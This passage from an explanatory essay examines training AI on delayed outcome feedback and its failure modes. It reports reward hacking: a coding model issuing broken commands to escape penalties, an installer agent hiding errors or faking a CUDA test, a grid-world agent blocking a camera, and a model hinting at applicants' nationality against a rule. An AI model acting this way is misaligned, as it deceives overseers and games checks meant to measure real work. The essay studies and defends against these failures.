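| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, although one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Their second ratings differed clearly, which is good evidence that people change their minds about misleading advice once they know the result.

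However, the tasks were unusually favorable. Each had a requirement that one fact could settle, and the researchers had that fact in a table. In effect, they checked it fully and told the evaluator the answer. The typical participant finished in about five minutes, so the hindsight rating came moments after the first one, and it was for a product that nobody had received. The study doesn't show how well people judge outcomes that are slow, incomplete or hard to interpret.

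### Training on what real users do later

Developers have begun to train on outcomes from real use but usually have to settle for ones that are easy to record. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes an agent trained on sessions that ended in a purchase and treats the purchase as reliable evidence that the agent met the user's needs. But the misled shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study also bought products. A purchase that the customer still wants a month later would be much better evidence.

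The most detailed study of this kind, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), concerns Ash, a mental health chatbot. The researchers recorded whether users came back. Ideally, they would have measured whether users' depression improved, but the standard questionnaire is a burden on users, and the results are biased because many drop out.

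Rewarding only the predicted chance that a user would return achieved little, because the predictions hardly differed between candidate replies. In simulated conversations, it raised the predicted rate of return by 0.78 percentage points. A weighted mix of 26 signals, including whether the user gained an insight or expressed appreciation, raised it by 1.54 points. The researchers then trained a chatbot on the mix and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 real users, while a similar number used the existing version. The share of users who returned rose by 2.15 points after one day and 2.60 points after seven.

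Some of the simpler rewards did harm in simulation. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the mix's gain in predicted return, but users wrote shorter messages and so showed fewer signs of distress. A developer who used those signs as the outcome would have concluded that users felt better. One training method produced a chatbot that repeated a meaningless filler, yet the model that predicted return scored it 7 points above the baseline. That model's input included the chatbot's words, so its predictions were not independent of them.

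Whether users return is also a doubtful measure of benefit, since people also return to a chatbot that makes them dependent. Zhu and colleagues point to evidence that people who use Ash more also improve more, but this doesn't show that persuading someone to return helps them improve.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how users respond to the model's work. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. According to AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026), the model learned to issue broken commands on hard tasks, because the training process discarded those episodes and so never penalized them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Users keep code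 when they haven't noticed anything wrong with it, so a subtle security flaw would pass Cursor's main test.

### Failures that surface late or never

In the installer example, the user can discover a hidden failure the next time they run CUDA, but only if a half-finished installation gives a different error from a missing one. Otherwise they learn only that CUDA isn't there, which they could already infer from the quiet log.

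Suppose the errors do differ, and the user has a 10% chance of running CUDA each day. If the evaluator is 50% suspicious of a quiet log, the agent learns to log its errors only if more than two thirds of hidden failures surface before the rating, the same share that a full check would have to cover. The developer must therefore wait 11 days. If the evaluator is 5% suspicious, the wait is 17 days. Cursor can train and release a new version of its model in about five hours, so ratings that arrive after 11 days would be for an agent that has already been replaced.

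Liang and colleagues prove a bound on what an evaluator misses by looking only N steps ahead. If each step's reward can vary by at most r and counts γ times as much as the one before, the omitted part changes the difference between two trajectories by at most

γ^(N+1) · r / (1 − γ).

The bound shrinks quickly as N grows, but N may need to be large. If a step is a day, γ is 0.99 and r is 1, an evaluator with 100 days of hindsight can still miss a difference of 36 points out of a possible 100. Getting this below 1 point takes more than a year of hindsight. The bound covers only what happens after the evaluator stops looking, so it leaves out anything they overlook before then.

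Developers can avoid waiting for a later outcome by predicting it from early signs. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) does this for a recommender system, using a learned prediction of what the user will do next instead of waiting to see whether the user returns. But this relies on a model's foresight instead of a person's, and an AI can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

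A hidden security flaw may never surface. The tidy but vulnerable program from the earlier example is worth −3 but gets a rating of 7 from an evaluator who misses the flaw. If there is a 5% chance that an attack reveals the flaw within a year, the average rating after a year is 0.95 · 7 + 0.05 · (−3) = 6.5, which is still higher than the 5 points for a safe but messy program. The safe program has the higher average only if the chance of the flaw surfacing within the year is above 20%.

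An evaluator could in principle correct this by deducting points for the full harm of each attack. If one flawed program in a thousand suffers an attack that warrants a deduction of 10,000 points, the average deduction per flawed program is the correct 10 points. But a developer who followed 300 flawed programs would have a 74% chance of seeing no attacks, and some attackers steal data without anyone noticing.

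*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes failures that no existing measurement can detect. They become known only when someone adds a new monitor or audits the output, or when the harm becomes visible in some other way. An agent's own decisions can also prevent the evidence from existing. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives the example of a shop that runs out of stock. Its sales records don't show the customers who left without buying anything, so the records understate the cost of ordering too little.

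### Outcomes with several causes

Even an outcome that everyone notices may have little to do with the agent. Suppose the user's graphics software breaks within a month after 90% of hidden failures, but also after 30% of decisions to quit, because of unrelated updates. An evaluator who was 50% suspicious of the quiet log, and who reasons correctly, becomes 75% suspicious if the software breaks and 12.5% suspicious if it doesn't. The evaluator gives a rating of −3.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

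A hidden failure then earns 0.9 · (−3.5) + 0.1 · 0.25 ≈ −3.1 on average. This is lower than the −2 it would earn without the delay, but still higher than the −4 for a visible failure, so the agent learns to hide its errors. Quitting earns about −0.9 instead of the 1 point it deserves, because the evaluator often blames the agent for problems that the updates caused.

Belief-aware inference could make better use of these ratings, because the evaluator's suspicion varies with the outcome. Dividing the 3.75-point difference in ratings by the 0.625 difference in suspicion gives the correct result, that a hidden failure is 6 points worse than quitting.

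In long episodes, it can also be unclear which action caused the result. *RELACE* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to each action it took, first given the information it had at the time and then with the final result added to its prompt. The change in probability helps to show which actions deserve credit. However, the method takes the result from the agent's final observation, so if that observation is a log that doesn't show a failure, the method can't trace the failure back to an action.

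### When the AI can change the measurement

An AI that can affect the later measurement may get more reward by falsifying it than by doing good work. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements so that a result looks good when it isn't. In the installer example, the agent could replace the program that tests CUDA with one that always reports success. A later test would then make the evaluator more confident that a failed installation had worked.

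*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds against hindsight feedback for AI systems much more capable than people. Its method rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful the evaluator expects it to be. Later events don't change that reward, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick several steps ahead.

They tested this in a small grid world where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but the agent can get more reward by obstructing the camera's view and pushing in two blocks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the published results and found that the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in none after training with MONA.

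Another of their experiments shows how rewarding outcomes can bring the problem back. A language model had to rewrite loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a decision was then based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. When they scored each rewritten application by letting an unchanging copy of the model make the decision, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It did this without falsifying the outcome, which didn't measure whether the model had followed the rule.

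With MONA, the agent can't learn good strategies whose value the evaluator doesn't foresee, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems. MONA also relies on evaluators to recognize a bad action when they see it. Hiding an error message takes a single command, so an evaluator who sees only the log would still reward that command. In short trial runs, Heath replaced the ideal evaluator with a learned one. The best version never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the ideal evaluator.

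Whether it is safer to reward predicted or measured outcomes depends on which the AI can influence more easily. A shopping chatbot can sway a customer's expectations but can't change a television's resolution, so it is safer to reward the outcome measured later. An agent with full control of a computer may find it easier to fake a test result than to persuade a careful evaluator in advance, so rewarding the evaluator's prediction may be safer.

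A developer could also try to detect tampering. Roger and colleagues built four datasets for this, one based on the vault with the diamond. Short programs try to protect or steal the diamond, and three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed contents. In one case, a thief takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code falsifies the other two measurements. A detector learns from simple cases without tampering and from harder ones where nobody has labeled what really happened.

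One technique detects tampering by looking for signs that also appear when the measurements disagree, since a failed attempt at tampering often alters some measurements but not all. It beat simple methods on three of the four datasets, but no technique matched a classifier trained on the correct answers. On the dataset closest to ordinary programming, where a function may pass its tests and still be wrong, the simple methods did better than the new ones.

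These 2023 results came from small models, so current models might do better, but the problem has become more pressing. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that when models exploit loopholes in test tasks, the test results may not measure what evaluators think they measure.

Detection also needs several measurements that are hard to fake together. A commenter on the researchers' post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objected that developers can't build such measurements for most important tasks. The objection is weaker for the installer, where a log entry, a test program and the user's own work can all show whether CUDA runs. It is much stronger for a hidden security flaw, because the program can pass every ordinary test without tampering until someone attacks it.
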